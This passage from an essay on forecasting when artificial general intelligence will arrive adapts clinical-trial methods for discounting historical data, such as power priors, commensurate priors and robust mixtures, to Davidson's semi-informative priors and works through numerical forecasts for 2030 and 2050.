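This is well above 17.4%, the most she could get at 1/100 by discounting the old failures while counting each later year as one trial. She can exceed that limit by changing the unit because the unit also determines the number of future trials.

Every number in the formula has quadrupled except the 99 virtual failures. Dividing everything by four gives the years the weight they had when a new year was one trial, but it cuts the virtual failures to about 25. The forecaster is therefore in effect using a first-trial probability of about 1/26. Under Laplace's rule, the unit hardly matters because there is only one virtual failure.

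Choosing a unit means deciding what the first-trial probability describes. If 1/100 was the chance of success in a year like 1957, when compute was growing slowly, a year like 2026 should have had a much higher chance, even before the forecaster counted any failures. The early years had a much lower chance if 1/100 instead describes a year like 2026. Davidson took his probabilities from the history of many technologies, so they describe a year of work in a typical research field, which might not resemble either 1957 or 2026.

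His exchange rate gives a way to choose. In a typical field, total researcher-years grow at 4.3% a year and so double in about 16.5 years. If those 16.5 years are worth five doublings of compute, each doubling is worth 3.3 years of typical research. An old year of AI then counts as about 2.0 trials and a new year as about 7.6. With these numbers, a forecaster who starts from 1/100 gets a 36% chance of AGI by 2050, and one who starts from 1/300 gets 26%.

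Counting an old year as one trial implies an exchange rate of about ten doublings of compute for each doubling of research, while counting a new year as one trial implies about 38. Davidson's evidence from ImageNet suggests 5.5, so if compute is the right measure of effort, the 31% is easier to justify than the 16%. But that evidence comes from one image-recognition test over seven years, and Davidson presents the rate as speculative. A forecaster who doubts that larger training runs bring AGI closer has no reason to give a new year extra trials.

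### Can present growth last until 2050?

Both the 16% and the 31% are based on compute growing fivefold a year for another 24 years, which would multiply it by about 6 × 10^16. Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 costs $1 billion. Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036 and then halve every two and a half years. Even with those savings, the largest run in 2050 would cost hundreds of millions of times what the world economy produces in a year.

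The next table shows forecasts in which present growth ends earlier. Compute then doubles every 20 months, as it did before deep learning, so each later year counts a quarter as much as a present year. All the forecasts start from a first-trial probability of 1/100.

| Fivefold growth ends in | Cost of the largest run by then | AGI by 2050, new year as one trial | Old year as one trial | Exchange rate of one to five |
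|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $200 billion | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| 2036 | $550 trillion | 10% | 20% | 24% |
| 2050 | $7 × 10^22 | 16% | 31% | 36% |

Only the first row is affordable on these assumptions. A $550 trillion training run would cost about five times the world's annual output. Developers could keep going a little beyond 2030, or the price of compute could fall faster than Davidson expected, but the price would have to fall far faster to change the result.

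If growth slows after 2030, the choice of unit still doubles the forecast, from 7% to 14%. But the 7% is below the 12% that the forecaster gets with calendar years and no discount. If she gives years in the 1980s little weight because compute was growing slowly, she must also give little weight to years in the 2040s. Under Laplace's rule, the slowdown also lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 45% to about 23%, slightly less than the 25% with no discount.

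In every row, the forecast for 2030 is 3% if a new year counts as one trial, 7% if an old year does, and 9% at the exchange rate of one to five, compared with 2.3% for calendar years. So a discount based on compute raises the near-term forecast more reliably than the long-term one. A forecaster who uses it should expect the chance of AGI to be concentrated in the next few years and to drop once spending can no longer keep up.

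Growth in the number of researchers could last longer. Davidson cites 22,400 people who published AI research in 2019. If that number grew 11% a year, it would reach about 570,000 by 2050, which is large but possible. He expects the number to level off eventually, since otherwise most of humanity would end up working on AI. Each year would then add a smaller percentage to the total and so contain fewer trials.

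### Why not count every operation equally?

A forecaster might find it simpler to count every computer operation as one trial, regardless of when it took place. The period before 2012 would then have almost no weight, because recent training runs have used vastly more compute than everything before that year.

This gives absurd forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, after a large number of failures, the chance of at least one success reaches one half by the time the number of trials doubles. If compute grows fivefold a year, the total doubles in about five months, so the forecaster would give AGI an even chance of arriving within five months. If it didn't arrive, she would say the same about the next five. If she had used this method at the end of 2011, with the same growth in compute, she would have put the chance of no AGI by the end of 2026 at about one in thirty billion.

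A much lower first-trial probability does not solve the problem, because she would still be claiming to know the difficulty of AGI more precisely than anyone does. Suppose she sets that probability so that AGI has an even chance of arriving by the time total compute reaches 10^41 operations, Davidson's figure for the whole of evolution. The chance is then 9% by 10^40 operations and 91% by 10^42. She has put more than four fifths of her probability into a hundredfold increase in compute, which takes less than three years at fivefold growth.

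Davidson uses percentage increases mainly because counting absolute amounts of research or compute concentrates nearly all the probability within one or two factors of ten, whereas he is uncertain over many more. Counting absolute amounts also fails to account for diminishing returns, since an extra year of work adds less to a field that has already had a million years of work than to one that has had ten.

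Counting doublings avoids both problems. By the end of 2026 there have been about 68 doublings of compute without AGI, and Laplace's rule gives an even chance of AGI within the next 69. At the present rate of growth, that means an even chance within about thirty years instead of five months.

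## Whether the data can determine the discount

A forecaster who finds the measures of effort too uncertain can't estimate a0 from the record of AGI research instead, because both the old and new eras contain only failures. In medicine, statisticians treat a0 as unknown and estimate it from the trials. If the old and new patients responded at similar rates, the estimate is high and the old trial counts for more. For AGI, the estimate depends mostly on the forecaster's initial prior and her beliefs about the old era, and two versions of the method can give opposite results.

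### Giving the discount its own prior

Ibrahim and Chen multiplied the power prior by a prior for a0, usually a beta distribution:

π(θ, a0 | D0) ∝ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) × π(a0).

This is the joint power prior, which they used for the zidovudine trials. Updating it on the new data gives a distribution for a0 as well as for θ.

The formula is flawed because multiplying the likelihood by a constant k can change the conclusions, when it should make no difference. The rescaling at the end removes the constant if a0 is fixed, but if a0 varies, the constant becomes k^a0, which changes the relative weights of different values of a0. Ye and colleagues point out that two statisticians can therefore reach different conclusions from the same trial if one writes down the likelihood patient by patient and the other uses only the totals. Neuenschwander and colleagues had raised the problem in 2009.

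The effect can be enormous. In the earlier clinical example, 20 of 100 old controls and 12 of 40 new ones responded. Suppose the statistician considers only a0 = 0 and a0 = 1 and thinks them equally likely. If she writes the old likelihood patient by patient, as p^20 × (1 − p)^80, the joint power prior gives odds of about 2 × 10^22 to 1 in favour of ignoring the old trial (a0 = 0). If she uses the totals, which multiplies that likelihood by the number of ways to pick 20 patients from 100, about 5 × 10^20, the odds fall to 44 to 1.

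Duan, Ye and Smith corrected this in 2006 with the normalised power prior. They divided by the missing constant,

C(a0) = ∫ L(θ | D0)^a0 × π0(θ) dθ,

which makes the prior for θ a proper distribution at every value of a0. Any k^a0 now appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Both statisticians then find that the data favour pooling the trials, by 2.3 to 1. The correction also means that the old data can't change anyone's belief about a0 by themselves. Only the new data can, by turning out close to what the old data predicted or far from it.

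### Opposite answers for AGI

For AGI the integrals are simple. With one virtual success and b virtual failures, the initial prior is proportional to (1 − p)^(b − 1), where b is N − 1. The discounted old failures contribute (1 − p)^(55 × a0) and the recent ones (1 − p)^15. Since the integral of (1 − p)^(k − 1) from 0 to 1 is 1/k, the evidence for a given a0 under the joint power prior is proportional to

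1 / (b + 55 × a0 + 15).

In the normalised version, the forecaster divides by C(a0), which is proportional to 1 / (b + 55 × a0). The evidence becomes

(b + 55 × a0) / (b + 55 × a0 + 15).

This is the probability that someone using that discount at the end of 2011 would have given to fifteen more years of failure. Under Laplace's rule, where b is 1, it is 56/71 (79%) if she counted the old failures in full and 1/16 (6%) if she ignored them. The normalised version therefore favours full weight over none by 12.6 to 1, while the joint version favours none over full weight by 71 to 16, or 4.4 to 1.

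The table gives the chance of AGI by 2050 under two priors on a0. One puts half the probability on 0 and half on 1, and the other spreads it evenly from 0 to 1.

| First-trial probability | Prior for a0 | Normalised power prior | Joint power prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0 or 1, equally likely | 28% | 54% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 35% | 42% |
| 1/100 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 14.9% | 15.4% |
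| 1/100 | Uniform from 0 to 1 | 14.6% | 14.8% |

The choice of version hardly matters at 1/100, because the data have almost no influence on a0. The normalised version favours full weight by only 1.05 to 1, and the joint version favours zero weight by 1.5 to 1.

Even under Laplace's rule, a forecaster who starts with a uniform prior on a0 learns little from the data about how much the old failures should count. The average value of a0 moves from 0.50 to 0.58 in the normalised version and to 0.38 in the joint version.

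### Why the answers differ

In both versions, the 15 recent failures favour giving the 55 old ones full weight over none by 12.6 to 1 under Laplace's rule. The disagreement comes entirely from the old failures.

In the joint version, the old failures count as evidence about their own relevance. At a0 = 1, Laplace's rule gives 55 failures in a row a probability of 1/56. At a0 = 0, the old likelihood is 1, as if failure had been certain. By the end of 2011, before the deep learning era began, the forecaster would already favour ignoring the old failures over counting them in full by 56 to 1. The recent failures reduce this to 4.4 to 1.

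In the normalised version, choosing between a0 = 1 and a0 = 0 is equivalent to choosing between one yearly chance of success for both eras and two independent ones, each drawn from the same initial prior. With one shared chance, the probability of 70 failures is 1/71. With two independent chances, it is 1/56 × 1/16, or 1/896, which is smaller by the same factor of 12.6. The single chance explains the data better because both eras contain only failures.

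But most of that 12.6 comes from Laplace's rule giving AGI an even chance of arriving in 2012 when the old failures don't count. The fifteen failures since then are strong evidence against such a high starting probability. A forecaster who starts from 1/100 would expect fifteen failures whether or not the old ones count, so she learns almost nothing from them about whether the eras are alike.

The joint version is also more reasonable here than in medicine. There is only one way for all 55 years to fail, so the likelihood is the same whether she lists the years or counts them. The joint version's odds are also exactly right under the hypothesis that AGI was impossible before 2012, which is why giving a hardware barrier an even chance produced the same 54% earlier. Intermediate values of a0 have a similar meaning. At a0 = 0.4, the joint version treats 22 of the 55 old years as real chances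 to build AGI and the other 33 as certain failures.

The forecaster has to decide what it means to ignore the old era. She might think that researchers then had some chance of success, unrelated to the chance today, or that they had no chance at all. The 55 failures always fit the second belief better, because it predicts them with certainty. She therefore needs independent grounds for it, such as the limits of old computers.

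### Davidson's mixture of start-times

Davidson faces the same choice in his central and high cases, which mix start-times of 1956 and 2000. The higher the probability a rule gave to AGI arriving by 2020, the more he reduces its weight.

A rule that starts in 2000 makes no forecast for earlier years. Davidson's description implies that the rule is not penalised for the failures in those years, which amounts to giving them a probability of 1. The joint power prior does the same when a0 = 0. This reading also fits Davidson's finding that updating the weights makes little difference to rules with a late start. The alternative is to give the years before 2000 their own unknown chance of success, as the normalised power prior does, so that the late-start rule is also scored on the 44 failures in those years.

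The next table compares the two methods at the end of 2026, using only calendar-year trials. Davidson's actual estimates also use trials defined by research and compute.

| First-trial probability | Initial weight on 2000 | Weight now, earlier failures certain | Weight now, earlier years have their own chance | AGI by 2050 under each method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 (central case) | 15% | 17% | 15% | 6.2% and 6.2% |
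| 1/100 (high case) | 80% | 84% | 79% | 15.5% and 15.3% |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 15% | 32% | 1% | 32% and 25% |

For the first-trial probabilities that Davidson considers reasonable, the scoring method changes the forecast by at most a fifth of a percentage point. His results depend instead on the initial weights, which he says he set by intuition and which seventy years of failure to build AGI have barely changed.

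Updating the weights makes a forecaster respond more strongly to failure overall, but Davidson calculates that raising the number of virtual successes by only about 0.2 would cancel this effect.

### Robust mixture priors

Statisticians in medicine often use a mixture too. A robust mixture prior gives some weight, γ, to a prior based on old data and the rest to a vague prior that ignores them. The best-known version, which Schmidli and colleagues introduced in 2014, is one of several that Chen, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *From priors to performance*, review. Its informative part comes from a set of earlier trials and allows for the differences among them. Once the new data are in, the weight on that part becomes

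γ × Z_I / (γ × Z_I + (1 − γ) × Z_V),

where Z_I is the probability that the informative prior gave to the new data and Z_V is the probability that the vague prior gave to them.

In the clinical example, a doctor who starts with γ = 0.5 ends up with a weight of 69% on the old trial, because 12 responses in 40 is reasonably close to 20 in 100. If 24 of the 40 new patients had responded, that weight would have fallen to about 0.02%. She can therefore include the old patients without committing to them, since a serious conflict with the new data would automatically reduce their weight to almost nothing.

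We have only one old record for AGI, and the natural informative prior is the initial prior updated on all 55 failures. The mixture is then identical to a normalised power prior in which a0 can only be 0 or 1. With equal starting weights and Laplace's rule, the informative part ends up with 93% of the weight, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is the same 28%.

No conflict has appeared that could make the forecaster abandon the old era, and her choice of vague prior matters more than the data. Suppose that, with the same data, she keeps Laplace's rule for the part that counts the old failures but lowers the first-trial probability to 1/100 for the vague part, which ignores them. The vague part then gives fifteen recent failures a probability of 87%, compared with 79% for the informative part. The evidence now favours ignoring the old era, by 1.1 to 1, and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 21%.

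### Theorems on estimating the discount

The discount is hard to estimate even from large amounts of varied data. Shen, Carvalho and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved what happens when the old and new data sets both grow without limit and keep a fixed ratio of sizes, r. If the two estimated rates differ by any fixed amount, the distribution for a0 collapses to zero. But if they agree exactly, it does not collapse to one. It approaches the prior for a0 multiplied by

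√(r × a0 / (r × a0 + 1))

and rescaled. With a uniform prior and two data sets of equal size, the average a0 rises only from 0.50 to 0.58, although the data are unlimited and in perfect agreement.

The collapse to zero happens because large samples can reveal tiny differences. Suppose the response rate is 20% in an old trial and 21% in a new one, a gap that might be medically trivial, and the statistician considers only a0 = 0 and a0 = 1. With a thousand patients in each trial, the normalised version favours pooling by about 19 to 1. With a hundred thousand in each, it favours ignoring the old trial by about 20,000 to 1.

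Agreement between the old and new data is much less informative. A prior based on half of the old patients predicts the new result nearly as well as one based on all of them, because chance variation in the new trial limits the accuracy of both. The data therefore can't strongly favour a0 = 1 over a0 = 0.5.

Pawel and colleagues had already found in 2023 that a0 does not converge to 1 for normal data or for counts of successes. Shen and colleagues proved the same for generalised linear models, a family that includes logistic regression. More encouragingly, they also showed that for normal data and samples of any size, a0 is more likely to be near 1 when the two averages agree exactly than when they differ. Ye and colleagues proved that if the data agree closely and the prior for a0 doesn't favour low values, the most probable a0 is close to 1. That can be misleading when the distribution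 is nearly flat. In the AGI case, with Laplace's rule and a uniform prior on a0, the most probable value is exactly 1, but it is only 1.2 times as probable as 0.5.

The large-sample theorems don't strictly cover the AGI record. The theorem about disagreement requires a finite difference between the two estimates on the log-odds scale, and a record with no successes puts both estimates at minus infinity. Under the exact formula, if both eras grew in the same proportion, the multiplier for a0 would approach r × a0 / (r × a0 + 1), without the square root. With half a virtual success in the initial prior instead of one, the limit would include the square root. So the answer would depend on the initial prior even with unlimited failures, whereas ordinary data would eventually outweigh it.

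Under Laplace's rule and a uniform prior on a0, a record a thousand times as long, with 55,000 old failures and 15,000 recent ones, would raise the average a0 from 0.58 to 0.59.

### Choosing a prior for the discount

Since the data provide so little information about a0, a statistician should choose its prior with care. Shen and colleagues suggest that she imagine two outcomes in advance, one in which the new data match the old exactly and one in which they differ by the most she could tolerate. She states how much she would want to borrow from the old data in each case, and their procedure finds the beta prior that comes closest to producing those amounts. This prior is often quite different from a uniform one.

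Another approach starts from how much the true rate is likely to vary. Shen, Psioda and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Connection Between the Normalized Power Prior and Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, study models in which each trial has its own true average, drawn from a common distribution with variance v. For normal data with a known variance σ0² and one old trial of n0 patients, a power prior gives the same answer as such a model when

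a0 = 1 / (1 + 2 × v × n0 / σ0²).

A prior for v therefore implies a prior for a0. In the clinical example, suppose that true response rates typically vary by about five percentage points between trials. If we treat the data as roughly normal, a0 is 0.24, so the hundred old patients count as 24. A doctor may well find it easier to estimate how much response rates vary than to choose a0 directly, and she can use records of other trials to do it.

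An AGI forecaster can't check her answer in the same way, because there are no earlier eras in which AGI arrived at known rates. Either method would leave her with a distribution for a0 very close to the one she started with.

### The methods on real trials

Even with real successes and failures to learn from, statisticians get different answers from different methods. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on two trials of interferon for melanoma, an aggressive skin cancer. The older trial, with 262 patients, found a larger benefit than the newer one, with 426, so there was some reason to doubt that the two were compatible. The table gives the estimated increase in the share of patients alive and free of relapse after two years, using one of the two survival models the researchers tried.

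| Method | Estimated benefit | Probability of any benefit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the old trial | 5.3 points | 87% | −4.2 to 14.5 |
| Commensurate prior | 5.4 points | 88% | −3.8 to 14.6 |
| Power prior with a0 fixed at 0.5 | 7.5 points | 96.5% | −0.6 to 15.5 |
| Normalised power prior | 8.0 points | 98% | 0.3 to 15.7 |
| Power prior with a0 set by patient characteristics | 8.4 points | 99% | 1.2 to 15.5 |

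Someone who treats an interval above zero as proof that the drug works would reach that conclusion with the last two methods but not with the others. The commensurate prior, which centres the new rate on the old one, borrowed almost nothing here. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to their setup, which let the trials share the effects of traits such as age but not the underlying risk of relapse. A method's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much it will borrow.

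In the last row, the statisticians set a0 without looking at the new outcomes. They grouped patients by how likely someone with their characteristics was to belong to the newer trial, and borrowed more within groups where the two trials overlapped. They excluded patients from the older trial who fell outside the range of those in the newer one.

This resembles setting the discount from compute or research effort, and it has the same advantage for AGI of not needing any successes. But its quality depends on the characteristics chosen. If the forecaster compares years by the size of the largest training run, hardly any year before 2012 falls within the range of the years since, so she would exclude nearly the whole old era. If she compares them by the growth in the number of researchers, many old years would qualify.

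Chen and colleagues also returned to the zidovudine trials to decide which patient characteristics belong in the model. The leading combination (age, treatment and CD4 cell count, a measure of immune health) had a probability of 54% on the old trial alone and 56% after the new trial was added. Among the models that included the CD4 count, the new data were almost equally probable under each, so the ranking came mainly from the old trial. Similarly, a forecaster who starts from 1/100 can do the calculation correctly and get back only the assumptions about a0 that she put in.

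### Data that could separate the eras

More years of failure would not help much. If AGI still hasn't arrived by the end of 2050, the deep learning era will contain 39 failures instead of 15. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the odds in favour of full weight would rise from 1.05 to 1.11.

The arrival of AGI might not settle the question either, because one success is too little data to estimate a rate, let alone compare two. If AGI arrived in 2027, the normalised version under Laplace's rule would still favour counting the old failures in full, by 3 to 1, because a forecaster who ignored them would have expected AGI much sooner. At 1/100, the same event would favour ignoring them by 1.4 to 1.

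She would learn more about a0 from a dozen successes spread across both eras than from any number of failures. Machines have reached many lesser milestones, such as beating the world chess champion in 1997 and one of the best Go players in 2016. In an invented example, researchers reached at least one milestone on an agreed list in 6 of the 55 old years (11%). If they also did so in 6 of the 15 recent years (40%), the normalised power prior with a uniform initial prior would favour ignoring the old record by 5.8 to 1. If they did so in only 2 of the 15 (13%), it would favour pooling by 4.1 to 1.

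To use the result, though, the forecaster must assume that the old record is as relevant to AGI as it is to the milestones. This could easily be wrong. Deep learning may have made it much easier to master one game after another without much progress toward the general abilities that AGI requires. In that case she should ignore the old milestone record when predicting milestones but still count the old failures when predicting AGI.

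Another difficulty is that a list written today would favour the things that deep learning turned out to do well. The forecaster would want AI goals that researchers wrote down before 2012, including those that nobody has reached. Davidson suggests a similar test of his whole method, using what people in 1920 thought would be the big developments of the twentieth century. The forecaster would also have to allow for researchers having reached the easier goals first. If they have been reaching the remaining, harder ones at the same rate as before, their methods have improved, so equal rates in the two eras would not show that the eras are alike.

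## Commensurate priors and a changed rate of success

A power prior assumes that the yearly chance of success, p, never changed. It gives the old failures less weight but still treats them as evidence about the same p that applies in 2027. This is odd, since the usual reason for discounting them is that better computers and methods have changed p. A commensurate prior gives each era its own rate, and the forecaster decides how far apart the two rates are likely to be.

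### A new rate centred on the old one

The method comes from *Hierarchical Commensurate and Power Prior Models for Adaptive Incorporation of Historical Information* (Hobbs, Carlin and colleagues, 2011). They were worried that borrowing old data can produce too many false positives when the old and new results conflict. *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials* (Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin, 2012) extended the method to a wider family of regression models and presented it as a development of Pocock's 1976 method.

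If θ0 is the old quantity and θ the new one, the prior is

θ ~ Normal(θ0, 1/t).

A commensurate prior centres the new quantity, θ, on the old one, θ0, and the precision t (one divided by the variance) sets how closely θ must follow θ0. Both sets of data count in full, the old as evidence about θ0 and the new as evidence about θ. Because a response rate p has to stay between 0 and 1, statisticians can apply the normal distribution to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

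Suppose the old response rate was exactly 20%. With a precision of 100 on the log-odds scale, the new rate has a 95% chance of being between 17% and 23%, so the doctor is close to pooling the two trials. As the precision rises further, the two rates become identical. With a precision of 0.01, the new rate could be almost anything, so she is in effect starting afresh.

She rarely knows the precision, and it is hard to estimate. In the slides *Bayesian Clinical Trial Methodologies*, Hobbs (2012) explains that when two trials agree, a huge range of high precisions fits the results about equally well. He therefore uses a spike-and-slab prior. The spike is a single large precision, at which the rates are practically the same. The slab spreads the rest of the probability evenly over a range of low precisions, which allow the rates to differ a lot. If the results agree, Bayes' rule shifts probability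 to the spike and the new estimate moves towards the old one, but if they conflict, probability shifts to the slab and the old data have little influence. This resembles a robust mixture prior, except that the slab is still centred on the old rate.

Hobbs tested the method in simulations that added 60 old control patients to a new trial of 180. The table shows how borrowing from the old patients changed the average squared error of the estimated treatment effect, compared with ignoring them.

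| True difference between old and new controls | Spike-and-slab | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|
| None | −13% | −19% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation | +1% | +25% |
| Half a standard deviation | +9% | +152% |

The spike-and-slab prior gives up some of the benefit of pooling, but it raises the error much less when the old controls are misleading. With three old studies instead of one, pooling raised the error by 475% in the worst case, and the spike-and-slab prior by 11%.

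The statistician still has to choose how much probability to put on the spike. In *Combining Nonexchangeable Functional or Survival Data Sources in Oncology*, Murray, Hobbs and Carlin (2015) found that modest changes to the slab hardly affect the results, but that the results can be sensitive to the weight on the spike. This sensitivity decreases as the new trial gets larger.

### Borrowing in a study of liver scans

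Murray and colleagues applied a version of the method to scans of 16 people, most of whom had tumours in the liver. Doctors inject a contrast agent and scan the liver repeatedly to measure how blood moves through it. A shorter scan exposes the patient to less radiation, so the researchers wanted to know how soon each measurement stabilises in cancerous tissue. They had 687 readings of each measurement and used those from non-cancerous tissue as the supplementary data.

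The prior probability that any given feature of the curve was practically the same in both tissues averaged 10%. For blood flow, the probability for the features describing the curve's shape rose above 90%, and the 95% intervals for the curve's rate of change became 27% narrower on average than without borrowing. For blood volume, the intervals became 18% narrower. For permeability, a measure of how easily fluid leaks out of the vessels, the shapes were clearly different, so the model borrowed little and the intervals became 4% wider.

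The model borrowed the shape of the blood-flow curve but not its level, which differed between the two tissues. A standard power prior applies one discount to the whole data set, so it would usually have had to borrow both or neither. Murray and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer commensurate priors. This advantage matters less for AGI, where the forecaster has only one rate to borrow.

A forecaster can also combine the two methods. Ibrahim, Nifong and Psioda, in *The Scale Transformed Power Prior with Applications to Studies with Different Endpoints*, describe a prior that raises the old likelihood to a power and lets the new parameter differ from the old one. An AGI forecaster might want both if she thinks the record of the 1960s is unreliable because few people were really attempting AGI, and that the chance of success has changed since then.

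### The limit on what old data are worth

For normal data with a flat initial prior, a commensurate prior with a fixed precision and a power prior give the same answer. If each old observation has variance s², the average of n0 of them locates the old value with variance s²/n0. The new value may differ from the old one by an amount with variance 1/t, so the old data locate the new value with variance s²/n0 + 1/t. Under a power prior that variance is s²/(a0 × n0). Setting the two equal gives

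a0 = 1 / (1 + n0 / (t × s²)).

The effective number of old observations, a0 × n0, is therefore always less than t × s², however many there are.

In the clinical example, s² is about 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If true response rates vary by five percentage points, as before, the difference between two trials has variance 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, and t is 200. The limit is then 200 × 0.16 = 32 patients.

In *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, Chen and Ibrahim (2006) prove that a power prior matches the hierarchical model, in which both averages vary around a common one, if and only if the prior on the common average is flat and a0 has the value given by the formula. In the formula, the variance of the difference between the two averages replaces 1/t. They extend the theorem to several old data sets. In the clinical example, an unlimited number of very large old trials would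 raise the limit from 32 patients to 64, because the trials' separate deviations from the common average would cancel out.

For data that are not normal, the match is only approximate. Chen and Ibrahim replace each likelihood with a normal curve centred on its maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. This approximation works when both samples are large. They use the resulting weight as the starting point for a sensitivity analysis. For the zidovudine trials the weight was 0.415, so the 823 old patients counted as about 342. The 95% interval for the drug's effect then narrowly included zero, whereas at full weight it did not.

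The approximation breaks down when there are no successes, because a0 then depends on how the forecaster writes down the rate. The maximum likelihood estimate of the old AGI rate is zero. On the scale of yearly rates, s² is p × (1 − p), which is also zero, so the formula gives a0 = 0 and she would ignore the old era. On the log-odds scale, s² is 1/(p × (1 − p)), which is infinite, so the formula gives a0 = 1 and she would count the old era in full.

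### Three possible rates for AGI

It is safer to work with the rates directly. Suppose the yearly chance of AGI in the old era was 0.5%. The forecaster gives a 50% chance that the rate has stayed the same in the deep learning era, a 25% chance that it is five times lower, and a 25% chance that it is five times higher. The 50% on "no change" serves as the spike. The forecaster then updates these weights using the 15 failures since 2012.

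| Yearly rate since 2012 | Initial weight | Chance of 15 failures | Weight now | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25% | 98.5% | 28% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 92.8% | 53% | 2.0% | 11% |
| 2.5% | 25% | 68.4% | 19% | 9.6% | 46% |
| Weighted average | | | | 3.0% | 15% |

If she had not allowed for a change in the rate of success, the chance of AGI would be 2.0% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. Allowing for one raises the first figure by half, to about 3%, and the second by about a third, to 15%, although she thought the rate was as likely to fall as to rise. More than half of the 15% comes from the highest rate, which now has a weight of only 19%.

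The weights have barely moved, because fifteen failures are likely at any of the three rates. Hobbs also describes a method that estimates the drift from the data. It squares the difference between the old and new averages and subtracts the part that chance would explain. For AGI both observed rates are zero, so this method would set the drift to the smallest value the statistician allows and pool the eras almost completely. That would be a mistake, since a fivefold change in such a low rate would probably have produced the same record.

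The example assumes that the rate changed once and then stays the same until 2050. If the forecaster thinks another change of the same kind could happen at the end of 2026, with the same weights, the chance of AGI by 2050 rises from 15% to 20%.

### Why uncertainty raises the average

The lowest of the three rates is a fifth of the middle one and the highest is five times it, so they are symmetric in ratios but not in percentage points. The lowest is 0.4 points below the middle rate of 0.5% and the highest is 2 points above it, which brings the average to 0.9%. A commensurate prior on the log-odds scale also raises the average. When rates are low, the average new rate is roughly exp(1/(2t)) times the old one, where t is the precision, so a lower precision means a higher average. The three rates have about the same spread as a prior with a precision of 0.8, which would make the average new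 rate almost double the old one.

If she had instead chosen 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.9%, which are evenly spaced in percentage points, the average would have been 0.5%. The 15 failures would then have lowered the chance of AGI by 2050 slightly, to 10.9%, compared with 11.3% for a rate known to be 0.5%. The increase to 15% therefore depends on spacing the rates by ratio, which seems the better choice for AGI. A rate of 0.5% can't fall by two points but could easily rise by two, and forecasters who disagree about the difficulty of AGI usually disagree by factors, not by fractions of a point.

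However, wider uncertainty doesn't always mean a higher forecast. In the next table, the old rate is still 0.5% and the weights are the same, but the size of the possible change varies.

| Possible change in either direction | Average rate before the 15 failures | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 2.0% | 11% |
| Factor of 2 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 12% |
| Factor of 5 | 0.9% | 3.0% | 15% |
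| Factor of 10 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 17% |
| Factor of 20 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 13% |
| Factor of 100 | 12.8% | 1.3% | 7% |

With a factor of 100, the highest rate is 50% a year, and fifteen failures have practically ruled it out. They are no evidence against the lowest rate, 0.005%, so the forecast ends up below the one that allowed for no change. A very low precision therefore differs from a power prior with a0 = 0, which returns the forecaster to her initial prior. The low precision leaves her with extreme rates, and a record of failure eliminates only the high ones. In medicine this is rarely a problem, because the new trial usually includes both successes and failures, which rule out both very high and very low rates.

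### How low was the old rate?

The weakest part of the example is the 0.5%, which is an assumption. Fifty-five years without a success put an upper limit of about 5% a year on the old rate, because at 5.3% there would have been only a 5% chance of so many failures in a row. The record gives no lower limit, because a rate of 0.01% a year makes 55 failures 99.5% likely, and lower rates make them more likely still. A commensurate prior centres the new rate on the old one, so the forecaster has to estimate where in this range the old rate was, and she can only do that from her initial prior.

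A prior that is harmless in medicine can badly distort a forecast of AGI. For yes-or-no outcomes, the commensurate prior in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* starts with a vague normal distribution for the old log-odds, with a mean of zero and a variance of 100. If 20 of 100 old patients responded, this choice barely affects the estimate. With 55 failures and no successes, the median old rate is about one in 19,000 a year. Doubling the standard deviation, which might look more cautious, moves the median to about one in 15 million. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but the second practically rules out AGI unless the rate has changed enormously.

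The beta priors used for the earlier forecasts are safer, because their one virtual success makes extremely low rates improbable. The forecaster can update one of them on the 55 old failures and then suppose that a year since 2012 is worth a fifth of an old year, one old year or five old years, with the same weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. At such low rates, this is almost the same as dividing or multiplying the rate by five. After the old era, the chance that the next x old-style years all fail is

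(N + 54) / (N + 54 + x),

where 1/N is the first-trial probability. To get the forecast for 2050, she averages this over the three possibilities for the 39 years from 2012 to 2050 and divides by the same average for the 15 years that have already failed. The result is the chance of no AGI by 2050.

| First-trial probability | Average old rate after 55 failures | AGI by 2050, same rate in both eras | Up to five times lower or higher | Old era ignored (a0 = 0) |
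|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.8% | 25% | 23% | 60% |
| 1/100 | 0.65% | 12.4% | 14.0% | 17.4% |
| 1/300 | 0.28% | 6.1% | 8.3% | 7.1% |

The average old rate varies sixfold between the rows, although they all use the same record. In the last row, the forecast is higher than it would be if she ignored the old era. No power prior could do this, but a commensurate prior can because it allows the rate to have risen. Under Laplace's rule, allowing for a change slightly lowers the forecast. The old rate is already fairly high there, so the recent failures are stronger evidence against a rate five times higher.

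These calculations treat a fall in the rate as being as likely as a rise. If the forecaster has independent evidence that the rate has risen, she can move the centre of her estimate. Growth in compute suggested that a year since 2012 counts as about four earlier years. If she centres her estimate on four, keeps the same fivefold uncertainty on either side, and assumes compute keeps growing at its present rate, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 19% for a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 26% for 1/100. When she treated the factor of four as certain, the figures were 19% and 31%. At 1/300, moving the centre more than doubles the forecast, whereas the fivefold uncertainty added only about two points.
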